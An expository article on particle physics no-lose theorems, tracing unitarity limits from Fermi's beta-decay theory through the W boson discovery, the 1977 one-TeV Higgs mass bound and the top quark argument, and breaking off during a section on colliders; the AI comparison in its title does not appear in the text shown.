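# The no-lose theorem for the Higgs boson, and whether claims about dangerous AI name a comparable point of test

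## The first energy limit: Fermi's theory and the W boson, 1934 to 1983

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, took its first data, physicists could show that collisions at energies around 1 TeV had to reveal either a Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon. Their argument rested on laws that experiments had already confirmed.

Physicists call an argument of this kind a no-lose theorem. Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, defines it as a mathematical argument from currently established laws of nature that ensures a future discovery once experimental conditions become favourable enough. In particle physics, this mostly means a high enough collision energy. Physicists can state that energy, the win condition, without knowing what the experiment will find. Such arguments are very rare in science, but particle physics had several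 in a row. The simplest concerns Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactivity. The argument uses the same logic as the later one about the Higgs boson, but the arithmetic is easier and the outcome has been known since 1983.

### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If it emitted nothing else, conservation of energy would give every electron from a given decay the same energy. James Chadwick showed in 1914 that the electrons instead have a continuous range of energies, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carries away the rest of the energy. Fermi turned this into a theory in which a neutron changes into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at a single point in space. Raychaudhuri (2023), in *The Higgs Boson and its Physics*, recounts that *Nature* rejected Fermi's paper for containing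 "speculations too remote from reality to be of interest to the reader".

Fermi modeled his theory on electromagnetism but left out the exchanged particle. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging a photon, whereas the particles in Fermi's theory interact directly at a single point. Quigg (2015), in *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective*, calls this a perfectly reasonable first step, since electromagnetism has infinite range and the force behind beta decay reaches only about 10⁻¹⁵ cm. A single number, the Fermi constant G_F, sets the strength of the force, and experimenters can determine it from decay rates.

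Fermi's theory gave the right spread of electron energies and, with the same constant, the right lifetime for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists had to amend it in the 1950s, when experiments showed that the weak force (the force behind these decays) treats left and right differently, but they kept the idea that the particles interact at a single point. All this evidence came from a limited range of energies, which Hořejší (2022), in *Fundamentals of electroweak theory*, puts below about 1 GeV.

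An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is 1,000 GeV. Because mass and energy are interchangeable, physicists quote masses in the same units. A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.

### Why the amplitude cannot keep growing

Quantum theory gives only the probability of each possible outcome of a collision. Physicists find this probability by computing a number called the scattering amplitude and squaring its size. In practice they compute the amplitude by perturbation theory, which starts with a first estimate and adds corrections, each containing a further factor of the strength of the force. For a weak force, the first estimate is nearly right.

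In Fermi's theory, the first estimate of the amplitude follows almost entirely from units. The amplitude for two particles to collide and two to come out is a pure number, but the first estimate is proportional to the Fermi constant G_F, which is 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared. Something with units of energy squared must therefore multiply G_F. At high energy the masses of the light particles hardly matter, so the only such quantity left is the square of the total collision energy E, measured by an observer who sees the two particles approach with equal and opposite momentum. The amplitude thus grows as G_F E², and doubling the energy quadruples it. Hořejší checks this estimate against the full calculation and gets the same growth.

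Electromagnetism doesn't have this problem, because its strength is a pure number and needs no factor of energy to balance the units. Raychaudhuri compares it with Fermi's theory using the cross-section, the effective target area that one particle presents to another. When an electron and a positron annihilate into a pair of muons, the electromagnetic cross-section falls with energy as 1/E². If Fermi's constant replaces the electromagnetic coupling, the cross-section rises as E², without limit.

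Without limit is the trouble. The probabilities of everything that can happen in a collision, including the particles passing by undisturbed, must add up to exactly 1. This requirement is unitarity. To turn it into a ceiling on an amplitude, physicists split the collision by angular momentum. Two particles that meet head-on have no orbital angular momentum about each other, and two that would miss by some distance have more the wider the miss. Angular momentum does not change during the collision, so the probabilities must balance for each value J = 0, 1, 2, … separately. The pieces are called partial waves, and the amplitude M at scattering angle θ is their sum:

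M = 16π Σ (2J + 1) a_J P_J(cos θ)

Here P_J is a standard function of the angle (a Legendre polynomial), and a_J measures how much scattering occurs in that wave. By definition, a_J = (S_J − 1)/2i, where S_J is the amplitude for the wave to come out of the collision and S_J = 1 means that nothing happened. No probability exceeds 1, so the size of S_J cannot exceed 1. The size of S_J − 1 is therefore at most 2, and the size of a_J is at most 1.

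In a theory where particles interact only when they touch, particles that pass each other at any distance have no effect on each other. The whole amplitude is therefore in the J = 0 wave, and as it grows with energy, it eventually reaches the fixed upper limit for that wave.

The standard worked case is a muon neutrino striking an electron, with a muon and an electron neutrino coming out. For this reaction Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, give

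a₀ = G_F E² / (π√2)

The amplitude is about 0.0003 at 10 GeV and 0.03 at 100 GeV. It reaches 1 at E = √(π√2/G_F). Since π√2 is 4.443 and G_F is 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², E² is about 381,000 GeV² and E is about 617 GeV. At 1,000 GeV the formula gives 2.6, which is impossible for an amplitude of this kind.

### How exact the limit is

Other estimates of the limit differ. Hořejší uses elastic scattering of an electron neutrino on an electron, finds half the amplitude, and gets 870 GeV. *Implications Of The Higgs Discovery On Physics Beyond The Standard Model* (2015) gives the same figure and notes that the exact value depends on the process. *Neutrino Physics*, a set of lectures that starts from the cross-section, puts the limit near 500 GeV for each of the two particles, or about 1 TeV in total. The limit also depends on the bound chosen for partial waves. Quigg and Shrock use the most lenient bound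 and mention a stricter one, under which the real part of a_J may not exceed one half. The stricter bound would lower the 617 GeV limit to about 440 GeV.

The Fermi constant can be expressed as an energy v, defined by G_F = 1/(√2 v²), which comes to 246 GeV, so 617 GeV is √(2π) times v. Wulzer uses a much looser criterion, dropping the numerical factors to take the amplitude as roughly E²/v² and asking when it reaches 16π². This happens at E = 4πv, or about 3 TeV. Two changes to the calculation account for the difference between this figure and Hořejší's 870 GeV. Wulzer's amplitude is a quarter of the full amplitude for elastic scattering, which is 4E²/v², and the ceiling of 16π² is about three times the ceiling of 16π that corresponds to a limit of 1 on a₀.

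At 617 or 870 GeV, the first estimate from Fermi's theory gives an impossible answer. By 3 TeV, the corrections are as large as the estimate itself, so further calculation within the theory cannot fix the problem. For promising a discovery, 3 TeV is the better figure, because finding nothing by that energy would be hardest to explain away. Either way, the limit is accurate only to within a factor of a few, which is enough for deciding how large an accelerator to build.

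The high figure also matters less than it may seem. Reaching 870 GeV by firing neutrinos at electrons at rest would take neutrinos of about 750,000 TeV, as Hořejší points out. But the theory fails because of the growth as a power of the energy, which occurs in every reaction where two such particles go in and two come out, including reactions that a collider can produce.

### What breaks, and why that amounts to a guarantee

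Probabilities above 100% are a defect of the calculation, not of nature. Hořejší accepts this objection, since the equations of Fermi's theory guarantee that an exact solution would respect unitarity, but he calls it "rather academic" because nobody can solve the theory exactly. Adding corrections to the first estimate does not fix the problem either. Each further correction carries another factor of G_F and so, by the same argument from units, another factor of energy squared. The corrections also contain infinite sums. In electromagnetism, physicists absorb such infinities into a few measured constants, but in Fermi's theory they would need infinitely many, and a theory with that many adjustable constants predicts very little.

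Wulzer says that there is nothing conceptually wrong with the weak force becoming strong at high energy, but Fermi's theory cannot describe a strong force because it exists only as a perturbative calculation. Either some new particle or effect keeps the force from growing strong before the limit, or the force does become strong near the limit and collisions there follow laws that nobody has yet written down. "No-lose" means only that an experiment that reaches the limit will find something new in either case.

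The premises of the theorem were available for more than twenty years before physicists drew this conclusion. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a pre-war meeting at which Werner Heisenberg took the showers of particles seen in cosmic rays as a sign that quantum mechanics itself fails at short distances. George Gamow offered a less radical explanation, that reactions in Fermi's theory become more frequent as the energy rises. He had the wrong power of the energy, but he was right about the increase. According to Hořejší, nobody stressed until the early 1960s that this growth puts the theory in conflict with unitarity.

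### What the W boson does to the growth

The natural repair was to put back the piece that Fermi had left out. Suppose that the weak force has a carrier, as electromagnetism has the photon, but a heavy one: the W boson, with mass m_W and coupling strength g. In place of the constant G_F, the amplitude then contains a factor of roughly

g² / (E² − m_W²)

The E² hardly matters at energies far below m_W, so the factor is effectively a constant, like Fermi's. Far above m_W, the factor falls as 1/E² and cancels the growth. Fermi's theory is therefore the low-energy approximation to a theory with a W, which explains why it passed all its tests.

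Hořejší works this out for neutrino–electron scattering. The cross-section levels off, but the J = 0 wave still grows logarithmically, so slowly that it reaches the ceiling only at around 10²⁹ GeV, far beyond any conceivable experiment.

### Something below the limit, and a W at 80 GeV

The W was a hypothesis, one of many ways in which the growth might have stopped, and unitarity did not predict it. Matching the W theory to Fermi's at low energy gives G_F/√2 = g²/(8m_W²), which fixes only the ratio of the coupling to the mass. A light W with a small coupling would therefore produce the same beta decay as a heavy W with a large one.

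The figure of 80 GeV came from elsewhere. In 1961 Sheldon Glashow proposed a particular symmetry linking the weak force to electromagnetism, and in the late 1960s Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam completed the scheme, now called the electroweak theory. It ties the weak coupling to the known electric charge through one unknown, the weak mixing angle θ_W, so that, as Wulz (2023), in *Memories from the W Boson Discovery*, writes it,

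M_W ≈ 37 GeV / sin θ_W

The theory also requires a neutral partner, the Z boson, which makes possible a new sort of reaction in which a neutrino bounces off matter and remains a neutrino. In 1973 the Gargamelle bubble chamber at CERN recorded such reactions. The ratio of these reactions to the ordinary kind gave the first direct value of the mixing angle. That value implied a W mass between 60 and 80 GeV and a Z mass between 75 and 95 GeV (Di Lella 2023, *Remembering the W discovery*). Before that, experimenters had no idea what energy they needed. Later estimates settled at about 80 GeV for the W and 90 GeV for the Z.

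The prediction was therefore far more precise than the unitarity limit, but it could fail in more ways, because it needed the right symmetry and a correct reading of the neutrino data. Wulzer (2015), in *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs*, notes that the theorem uses no hypothesis about the new physics, so something would have turned up in these collisions even if every speculation about the W had been radically wrong.

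### The discovery of 1983

The expected masses were at least twice what the leading accelerators of the time could reach. In 1976 Carlo Rubbia, Peter McIntyre and David Cline proposed sending antiprotons around an existing proton accelerator in the opposite direction to the protons, so that the two beams would collide head-on. Antiprotons are scarce and leave their source with varying speeds and directions. The scheme became practical only with stochastic cooling, Simon van der Meer's method of measuring the drift of a bunch of particles and correcting it. After a successful test, CERN approved the conversion of its newest accelerator in 1978, dropping the idea of a new superconducting proton collider. The converted machine produced collisions at 540 GeV in 1981.

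Physicists used two detectors, UA1 and UA2, to look for a W decaying into an electron and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes, so the signature is a single energetic electron moving sideways with nothing visible to balance its momentum. Over many events, the electron's sideways momentum clusters near half the mass of the W. By the turn of the year 1982–83, UA1 had six candidates and UA2 had four. Ten events is a small number, but the background was minimal. Di Lella, who presented the UA2 results, recalls that "there was nothing else we could think of" that would produce them. Rubbia announced the discovery at a CERN seminar on 20 January 1983, and Di Lella confirmed it the next day. UA1 measured a mass of 81 ± 5 GeV, and UA2 measured 80 GeV, with an uncertainty of +10 and −6 GeV. The discovery of the Z followed within months, and Rubbia and van der Meer received the Nobel Prize in 1984.

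The electroweak theory passed a severe test when the W boson was found at 80 GeV. The discovery tested the theorem much less severely, because a particle at 30 or 400 GeV would also have been below the limit, as the theorem requires.

The CERN collider also never met the theorem's condition for a guaranteed discovery. Its collision energy of 540 GeV was below even the 617 GeV limit, and the usable energy was lower still because protons and antiprotons are composite. In each collision one quark meets one antiquark, and each carries only part of its beam's energy. Physicists chose the machine to suit the predicted W mass. If UA1 and UA2 had found nothing, the electroweak theory would have been in serious difficulty, but the unitarity argument would have been unaffected.

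Wulzer has no doubt that physicists would then have built higher-energy machines and kept looking for the W, or for whatever else lies behind Fermi's theory. Claims about what people would have done can be doubted, but the search for the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, is a real case to compare. Most physicists expected it to be far lighter than the 173 GeV at which it was eventually found, and several colliders searched for it without success. The search continued, and Wulzer credits this to a similar theorem, which required either a top quark or a substitute for it below the same 4πv. A null result below the limit only raises the minimum energy at which something new can appear. Only a null result at the limit would contradict the theorem, and it would overturn one of the established laws the theorem assumes.

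### Why a heavy W needs a Higgs boson

The W removed the growth from collisions involving only light particles, but the growth reappeared in the production of W pairs. A photon, which has no mass, has two polarisation states, both across its direction of motion. A massive particle of the same spin, such as the W, also has a third, longitudinal state, polarised along its direction of motion. Hořejší shows that if one simply adds a heavy W to Fermi's picture, the longitudinal states make the amplitude for a neutrino and an antineutrino to turn into a pair of W bosons grow as a power of the energy.

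The W's mass poses a second problem because it conflicts with a symmetry. The photon has no mass because the equations of electromagnetism keep their form when the phase of the electron's wave, which is a convention, is changed independently at every point of space and time. A photon mass would break this symmetry. The electroweak theory extends the same type of symmetry to the weak force, which keeps most of the theory's amplitudes from growing too large at high energy. But the symmetry also forbids writing a mass for the W directly into the equations, and a massless W would give the weak force a long range, which it does not have.

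The solution came from the physics of superconductors. Inside a superconductor, magnetic fields die away within a thin surface layer, as though the photon had acquired a mass. The laws of electromagnetism are unchanged, but the state of the material hides their symmetry. In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert, then Peter Higgs, then Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble showed that empty space could behave in a similar way. In the version that Weinberg and Salam adopted, a field with four components fills all of space and has a nonzero value in its lowest-energy state. That value is set by v, the same 246 GeV derived from the Fermi constant. The W acquires its mass, gv/2, by interacting with this field.

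Before the Higgs field gives the W and Z bosons mass, the four massless force carriers have two states each and the field has four components, for a total of twelve states. Afterwards the W⁺, the W⁻ and the Z have three states each and the photon still has two, which makes eleven. Three components of the field have become the longitudinal states of the heavy bosons. The twelfth state is a new particle with no spin, the Higgs boson, and the theory does not fix its mass.

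This leftover particle, the Higgs boson, also cancels the growth with energy that the symmetry leaves behind. When an electron and a positron turn into two W bosons, the contributions to the amplitude from the neutrino, the photon and the Z each grow with energy, and the symmetry makes the fastest growth cancel among them. Some slower growth remains because the electron has mass, though it is slight because the electron is so light. Quigg (2007), in *Higgs Bosons, Electroweak Symmetry Breaking, and the Physics of the Large Hadron Collider*, shows that the exchange of a Higgs boson cancels this remaining growth exactly, and adds that without a Higgs boson something else would have to cancel it. When longitudinal W bosons collide with each other, no such small factor limits the growth, and without a Higgs boson or a substitute the amplitude reaches its upper limit at around 1 TeV.

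## The 1977 calculation: a Higgs boson or something else near 1 TeV

In February 1977, six years before the discovery of the W boson, Lee, Quigg and Thacker calculated how heavy the Higgs boson could be before perturbation theory failed in the electroweak theory, as it had in Fermi's theory. The three were theorists at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977), a short letter, put the limit at about 1 TeV. They set out the full calculation a month later in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977).

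No experiment had yet placed a limit on the Higgs mass. Theorists had a lower limit of about 4 GeV but only suspected an upper one. Steven Weinberg had argued that 1/√G_F, about 300 GeV, is a natural mass scale for the weak force, and Martinus Veltman had concluded that perturbation theory might well break down if the Higgs mass were above roughly that value.

The argument contains two calculations, which later writers often treat as one. The first leaves out the Higgs boson and gives a collision energy, while the second includes it and gives a mass.

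### Why the amplitude for longitudinal W bosons grows

Logan (2022), in *Lectures on perturbative unitarity and decoupling in Higgs physics*, traces the growth to the longitudinal state. A W boson, like a photon, has a polarisation vector, an arrow showing the direction in which its field oscillates. For the two sideways states, the arrow's length does not depend on the particle's speed. The longitudinal arrow points along the motion, and relativity stretches it by a factor of E_W/M_W, the W's energy divided by its mass. At 1 TeV this factor is about 12. When two W bosons collide and two come out, the amplitude contains four such arrows, so it can grow as the fourth power of the energy.

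Without a Higgs boson, a W⁺ and a W⁻ can scatter in five ways. The incoming and outgoing particles can all meet at a point. The incoming pair can also merge into a photon or a Z, which then turns into a new pair, or the two can exchange a photon or a Z. Each contribution grows as E_W⁴/M_W⁴, but the symmetry of the electroweak theory fixes their relative strengths, and the fourth-power terms add up to zero.

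Experiments have confirmed a cancellation of this kind. At LEP, the electron–positron collider that previously occupied the LHC's tunnel, four experiments measured how often an electron and a positron turn into two W bosons. Quigg shows that the measured rate stays moderate, as the electroweak theory predicts, whereas a calculation without the Z gives a rate that keeps climbing and disagrees with the data.

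In W scattering, the part that survives the cancellation grows as the square of the energy:

M = g²(s + t)/(4M_W²) = (s + t)/v²

Here s is the square of the total collision energy, and t depends on the angle θ by which the particles are deflected. At high energy t = −s(1 − cos θ)/2, which is zero when the W bosons go straight on and −s when they bounce straight back. The second form of the amplitude uses M_W = gv/2. The coupling g cancels, so v is the only constant left in the growing part, and physicists knew its value from the Fermi constant long before anyone detected a W. Apart from a numerical factor, this is the same growth with energy as in Fermi's theory, but it now appears in collisions between W bosons, the particles that had removed it from the processes Fermi's theory described.

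### First calculation: the energy limit without a Higgs boson

Unitarity limits each partial wave. The J = 0 wave is the amplitude averaged over all angles and divided by 16π. The average of t is −s/2, so the J = 0 wave for W⁺W⁻ → W⁺W⁻ is s/(32πv²).

A pair of W bosons can also turn into a pair of Z bosons. Chanowitz (1998), in *Strong WW scattering at the end of the 90's*, gives an amplitude of s/v² for this reaction, the same at every angle. Unitarity applies to every starting state that quantum theory allows, including a superposition of a W pair and a Z pair, so the tightest limit comes from the superposition that scatters most. In units of s/(16πv²), the J = 0 wave is 1/2 from W pair to W pair, 1/√2 from W pair to Z pair (with a correction because the two Z bosons are identical), and zero from Z pair to Z pair. The largest eigenvalue of this two-by-two matrix is the wave for the superposition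 that scatters most, and it equals 1. The result is

a₀ = s/(16πv²)

Lee and colleagues write the same expression as G_F s/(8π√2), and Logan reaches it by a shortcut, leaving t out of the W⁺W⁻ amplitude.

The partial wave is 0.08 at a collision energy of 500 GeV and 0.33 at 1 TeV. It reaches 1/2 at √(8π) v, which is 1.23 TeV, and 1 at √(16π) v, which is 1.75 TeV and usually rounded to 1.8 TeV.

Both limits, 1 for the size of a_J and 1/2 for its real part, follow from unitarity, which confines a_J to a disc in the complex plane with radius 1/2 and centre i/2. The first estimate of an amplitude has no imaginary part, so any nonzero value lies outside the disc. This matters little while the amplitude is small, because the next correction supplies the small imaginary part that is missing. Near 1/2 the missing part is no longer small, so Logan prefers the limit of 1/2, but calls the choice largely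 a matter of taste and sees good arguments for the limit of 1 for deciding how big a tunnel the next collider needs.

This calculation uses only the measured properties of particles that experimenters had detected before 2012, and no hypothesis about the Higgs boson.

### How Higgs exchange stops the growth

A Higgs boson gives the W bosons two more ways to scatter. The pair can merge into a Higgs boson, or one W can pass a Higgs boson to the other. Together these add

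−(1/v²) [ s²/(s − m_H²) + t²/(t − m_H²) ]

to the amplitude, where m_H is the Higgs mass. At energies far below m_H this contribution is much smaller than (s + t)/v² and the growth continues. At energies far above m_H, the bracket approaches s + t + 2m_H². The growing part, s + t, then cancels exactly against the amplitude from the first calculation, and what remains is a constant:

M → −2m_H²/v²

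In their letter, Lee and colleagues note that the cancellation works only if the Higgs boson couples to the W with precisely the strength given by the Weinberg–Salam theory. If the coupling were κ times as strong, the Higgs contribution would be multiplied by κ², leaving a growing remainder of (1 − κ²)(s + t)/v². Several Higgs bosons could also cancel the growth together. Logan shows that if all of them are electrically neutral, the squares of their κ values must add up to 1. A second, heavier Higgs boson with coupling κ would then need a mass below roughly 870 GeV/κ, so a weaker coupling to the W allows a larger mass.

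*Lectures on EW Standard Model* (2017) points out that the growth cancels for any value of the Higgs mass m_H, so requiring the cancellation does not set a scale. The scale comes from the constant term left after the cancellation, which is proportional to m_H².

Chanowitz gives a formula that makes the reason for this easy to see. For W⁺W⁻ → ZZ, the J = 0 wave with a Higgs boson is

a₀ = s/(16πv²) − [s/(16πv²)] × s/(s − m_H²)

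While the energy is far below m_H, the first term dominates and the wave grows. It peaks at m_H, where the pair can merge into a real Higgs boson. Well above the peak, it settles at m_H²/(16πv²), the value the first term had when the collision energy equalled m_H. That value is 0.01 for a mass of 200 GeV and about a third for a mass of 1 TeV. If the Higgs boson is very heavy, the wave has already grown too large by the time the cancellation takes effect.

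The three components of the Higgs field that became the longitudinal states of the W and Z bosons also explain the result. Lee and colleagues showed that at energies far above the W mass, longitudinal W and Z bosons scatter from each other as those components would on their own, up to corrections of order M_W/√s. Physicists now call this the equivalence theorem. The components interact with strength λ = m_H²/(2v²). Since v is fixed, doubling the Higgs mass quadruples λ, so a very heavy Higgs boson implies a strong force among the W and Z bosons.

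### Second calculation: the limit on the Higgs mass

For W⁺W⁻ → W⁺W⁻ alone, dividing the constant 2m_H²/v² by 16π gives a partial-wave amplitude of size m_H²/(8πv²). Lee and colleagues required this to be at most 1, which allows Higgs masses up to √(8π) v, or 1.23 TeV.

They then looked for a tighter limit among all the reactions that could matter. Counting polarisation states separately, one can form 39 electrically neutral pairs from W and Z bosons, photons, Higgs bosons, an electron and a neutrino. For 35 of these, the partial waves stay small whatever the Higgs mass, except close to a resonance or at exponentially high energies. The other four are a longitudinal W pair, a longitudinal Z pair, a pair of Higgs bosons, and a Higgs boson with a longitudinal Z. The last of these does not mix with the rest. For the remaining three, the J = 0 waves at high energy are −m_H²/(8πv²) times these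 numbers:

| Pair before the collision | W⁺W⁻ after | ZZ after | HH after |
|---|---|---|---|
| W⁺W⁻ | 1 | 1/√8 | 1/√8 |
| ZZ | 1/√8 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| HH | 1/√8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 3/2. It belongs to a superposition that is a W pair with probability 1/2, a Z pair with probability 1/4 and a Higgs pair with probability 1/4. These numbers reflect a symmetry among the four components of the Higgs field, which are interchangeable at energies so high that the masses hardly matter. The superposition contains all four components equally, and the W pair accounts for two of them.

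Unitarity now requires (3/2) × m_H²/(8πv²) ≤ 1, or

m_H ≤ √(16π/3) v = √(8π√2/(3G_F)) ≈ 1 TeV

The exact value is 1,008 GeV. Under the stricter criterion, with 1/2 in place of 1, it would be 712 GeV.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Dicus and Mathur had found a similar limit in 1973. Dicus and Mathur used only ZZ → ZZ and quoted a Higgs mass below 1 TeV. With a correction for the identical Z bosons, Lee and colleagues get 1.4 TeV from that reaction alone. Their new contributions in 1977 were to combine all the channels, which gives the tightest limit, and to link the limit to the interactions of the Higgs field.

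### Why published figures run from 700 GeV to 3 TeV

All the quoted figures come from essentially the same physics, and almost all are simple multiples of v = 246 GeV. The multiples differ because authors set limits on different quantities, include different reactions and choose different criteria.

| Figure | What it limits | Reactions | Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 GeV | Higgs mass | W, Z and Higgs pairs combined | real part of a₀ at most 1/2 | √(8π/3) v |
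| 800 GeV | Higgs mass | unstated | unstated | none given |
| 870 GeV | Higgs mass | W⁺W⁻ alone | real part of a₀ at most 1/2 | √(4π) v |
| 1 TeV | Higgs mass | W, Z and Higgs pairs combined | size of a₀ at most 1 | √(16π/3) v |
| 1.2 TeV | Higgs mass | W⁺W⁻ alone | size of a₀ at most 1 | √(8π) v |
| 1.2 TeV | Collision energy without a Higgs boson | W and Z pairs combined | real part of a₀ at most 1/2 | √(8π) v |
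| 1.8 TeV | Collision energy without a Higgs boson | W and Z pairs combined | size of a₀ at most 1 | √(16π) v |
| 3 TeV | Collision energy without a Higgs boson | rough size of the amplitude only | amplitude at most 16π² | 4πv |

The figure of 1.2 TeV is the most confusing because it can be either a mass or an energy. *Strong gauge boson scattering at the LHC* (2009) uses it in both senses within a few lines. Papers also derive the pair of energies 1.2 and 1.8 TeV in different ways. Chanowitz (2004), in *The No-Higgs Signal*, gets both from one partial wave by changing the criterion. The lectures *TASI 2011* (2012) get 1.8 TeV from one scattering reaction and then 1.2 TeV from more constraining ones. By coincidence, 870 GeV is also both a limit on the Higgs mass and the energy that Hořejší found for Fermi's theory.

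The 800 GeV figure comes from a blog post, *Why We Need the Higgs, or Something Like It*, which does not show the calculation. It is reasonable as a rounded limit on the Higgs mass, since it lies between 712 and 870 GeV. The post also says that something has to happen before 800 GeV, but this does not follow, because the first calculation applies if there is no Higgs boson, and it gives a partial wave of only 0.21 at 800 GeV.

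The 3 TeV figure is Wulzer's and rests on the same loose criterion that he applies to Fermi's theory.

Experimenters need the mass figures to know up to what mass to search for a Higgs boson. If the search fails, they need the energy figures to know how energetic collisions between W bosons must be. The protons that emit the W bosons need far more energy than these figures.

### What the limit rules out and what it allows

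The 1977 calculation showed that, if the electroweak theory is correct, either a Higgs boson exists with a mass below about 1 TeV or the weak force among W, Z and Higgs bosons becomes strong at energies of about 1 TeV. In the second case, Lee and colleagues write, "weak interactions will approach the richness of low-energy strong interactions". Quigg later described 1 TeV as a conditional upper bound on the Higgs mass and, in *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong* (2016), also called it a tipping point.

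The argument allows a Higgs boson heavier than 1 TeV. *Introduction to Electroweak Symmetry Breaking* (2008) explains that perturbation theory is not valid if the mass is above the 870 GeV limit. As in Fermi's theory, unitarity is violated only in the calculation, not in nature. If the first estimate exceeds the unitarity limit, corrections must bring the total back below it, and the estimate is of little use when those corrections are as large as the estimate itself.

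A simple model shows how the growth can continue in the first estimate while the real amplitude stays within bounds. Let x stand for the first estimate, s/(16πv²). Chanowitz uses the formula

a₀ = x/(1 − ix)

which lies on the edge of the unitarity disc for every value of x. At low energy it is nearly equal to x. At 1.75 TeV, where the first estimate reaches 1, the size of a₀ is 0.71, and at 3 TeV, where the first estimate is almost 3, it is 0.95. The wave approaches its maximum but never passes it. Chanowitz does not present this as a true theory of what would happen, only as a way to estimate rates without contradicting unitarity.

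Physicists had already seen a force become strong in this way. Pions, the lightest particles made of quarks, scatter off each other at low energy with an amplitude of s/F_π², where F_π is a measured constant of 93 MeV. Weinberg derived this formula in 1966, before anyone had a theory of the strong force. It has the same form as the W amplitude, with F_π in place of v, so by the same unitarity limit, strong scattering should begin at about 650 MeV. Pions do scatter strongly there, and a short-lived particle called the rho meson appears in their collisions at 770 MeV. Chanowitz argues that this agreement supports the estimate at the TeV scale.

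The comparison also shows that a distinct new particle might appear only at an energy above the limit. The rho meson lies somewhat above the calculated energy. Simply scaling its mass up by v/F_π gives a mass of about 2 TeV for the corresponding particle in W scattering, and Chanowitz considers cases from 1.8 to 4 TeV. When the weak force becomes strong, W bosons are certain to scatter at rates near the maximum, whether or not a new particle appears at that energy.

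Lee and colleagues expected such particles, along with collisions that produce many W and Z bosons at once, but could not calculate the details. They also asked whether strong forces among the W and Z bosons might bind them into a particle that would behave like a light Higgs boson. They found no sign of one in a rough calculation, but could not rule it out.

The two alternatives are not sharply separate. A Higgs boson with a mass of several hundred GeV decays mostly into pairs of W or Z bosons, at a rate that rises as the cube of its mass. A particle that decays faster appears over a wider range of energies, called its width. The width is about 100 GeV for a Higgs boson of 600 GeV, and it approaches the mass itself as the mass nears 1 TeV. A Higgs boson that heavy would not produce a clear peak, and an experimenter might reasonably describe the same data as a very broad Higgs boson or as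 strong scattering.

Other mechanisms can stop the growth without a light Higgs boson or a strong force. Chanowitz discusses models with a fifth dimension of space, in which heavier relatives of the W, Z and photon cancel the growth and postpone the conflict with unitarity to tens of TeV. W scattering remains weak if these relatives have masses well below 1 TeV and becomes strong if they are heavier. The choice between a light Higgs boson and a strong force therefore holds only within the electroweak theory as Weinberg and Salam wrote it. The first calculation supports the more general claim that something, not necessarily a Higgs boson, must change the growing amplitude before about 1.2 to 1.8 TeV, or by 3 TeV on the most cautious criterion.

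In 1977 even the general claim depended on unconfirmed premises. Lee and colleagues noted that the W boson might not exist, or that its couplings might not follow the symmetry of the electroweak theory. Physicists discovered the W in 1983, and measurements of W pairs at LEP later gave strong evidence that its couplings do follow that symmetry.

### Why the bottom quark needed a partner

A similar argument applied to the top quark. The W boson turns quarks into one another in pairs, such as up and down, or charm and strange. Also in 1977, experimenters at Fermilab found a fifth quark, the bottom, with no known partner. Most physicists assumed that a sixth quark would complete the pair, and Wulzer shows that there was a stronger reason to expect one than the tidiness of the pattern.

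Consider a bottom quark and its antiparticle annihilating into two longitudinal W bosons. They can do so through a photon or a Z. If the top quark exists, there is a further contribution, in which the bottom quark emits one W, becomes a top quark for a moment, and then meets the antiquark to produce the second W. The reaction has the same structure as the one measured at LEP, with the bottom quark in place of the electron and the top quark in place of the neutrino. The fastest growth cancels only when all the contributions are present. Without a top quark, or with one too heavy to matter at the energy in question, the amplitude grows as

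g²E²/m_W² ~ E²/v²

Wulzer's criterion then gives the same limit as before, 4πv, or about 3 TeV. A top quark or something else that moderates the growth had to exist below that energy.

The argument assumes the W boson and its couplings, the existence of the bottom quark, and the way the bottom quark interacts with the Z. The last premise is essential because a bottom quark that was not part of a pair would couple to the Z with a different strength, and the growth would not occur. Measurements of that coupling therefore supported the theorem before anyone had found the top quark.

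Like the theorem for the W, this one set an upper limit but did not estimate the mass. The CDF and DØ experiments at Fermilab's Tevatron collider discovered the top quark in 1995. Its mass of 173 GeV is about one eighteenth of the limit. In the electroweak theory with all its known particles, only collisions among longitudinal W and Z bosons still had an amplitude that grew as the square of the energy.

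## From a bound on a theory to a guarantee for a collider, 1984 to 2010

The limit of 1.2 to 1.8 TeV applies to collisions between W bosons, and no laboratory can make a beam of W bosons because they decay almost at once. A proton collider has to get them from the quarks inside its protons, which occasionally emit one. It also has to produce enough energetic W collisions for experimenters to recognise the result, whether that is a light Higgs boson or a strong force among W bosons. If the collider could reveal only the light Higgs boson, physicists might find nothing even though the 1977 calculation was correct.

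Michael Chanowitz and Mary Gaillard, two theorists at Berkeley, worked out what a collider would need to cover both cases. After a shorter paper in 1984, they asked in *The TeV Physics of Strongly Interacting W's and Z's* (1985) which collider could tell a light Higgs boson from strong scattering among W and Z bosons.

### W collisions inside proton collisions

In their process, a quark from each proton emits a W or a Z, and the two bosons collide. Conservation of energy and momentum does not allow a quark to emit a real W, so each emitted boson has slightly the wrong energy for its momentum. The two can emerge as real particles only if they scatter off each other, so the number of pairs that emerge depends on how strongly they interact.

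Quarks and antiquarks also produce W and Z pairs when they annihilate. These pairs far outnumber those from scattering if W bosons interact only weakly, but if W bosons interact strongly, scattering becomes the larger source of pairs that have a high combined mass and come out at wide angles to the beams. Chanowitz and Gaillard proposed counting such pairs and looking for an excess.

### The equivalence theorem

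Predicting the size of the excess required an amplitude for W scattering that holds even when the force is strong and perturbation theory fails. The equivalence theorem, which Lee and colleagues had used in 1977, supplies one. It relates longitudinal W and Z bosons to the symmetry-breaking sector, meaning whatever gives these bosons their mass, with or without a Higgs boson.

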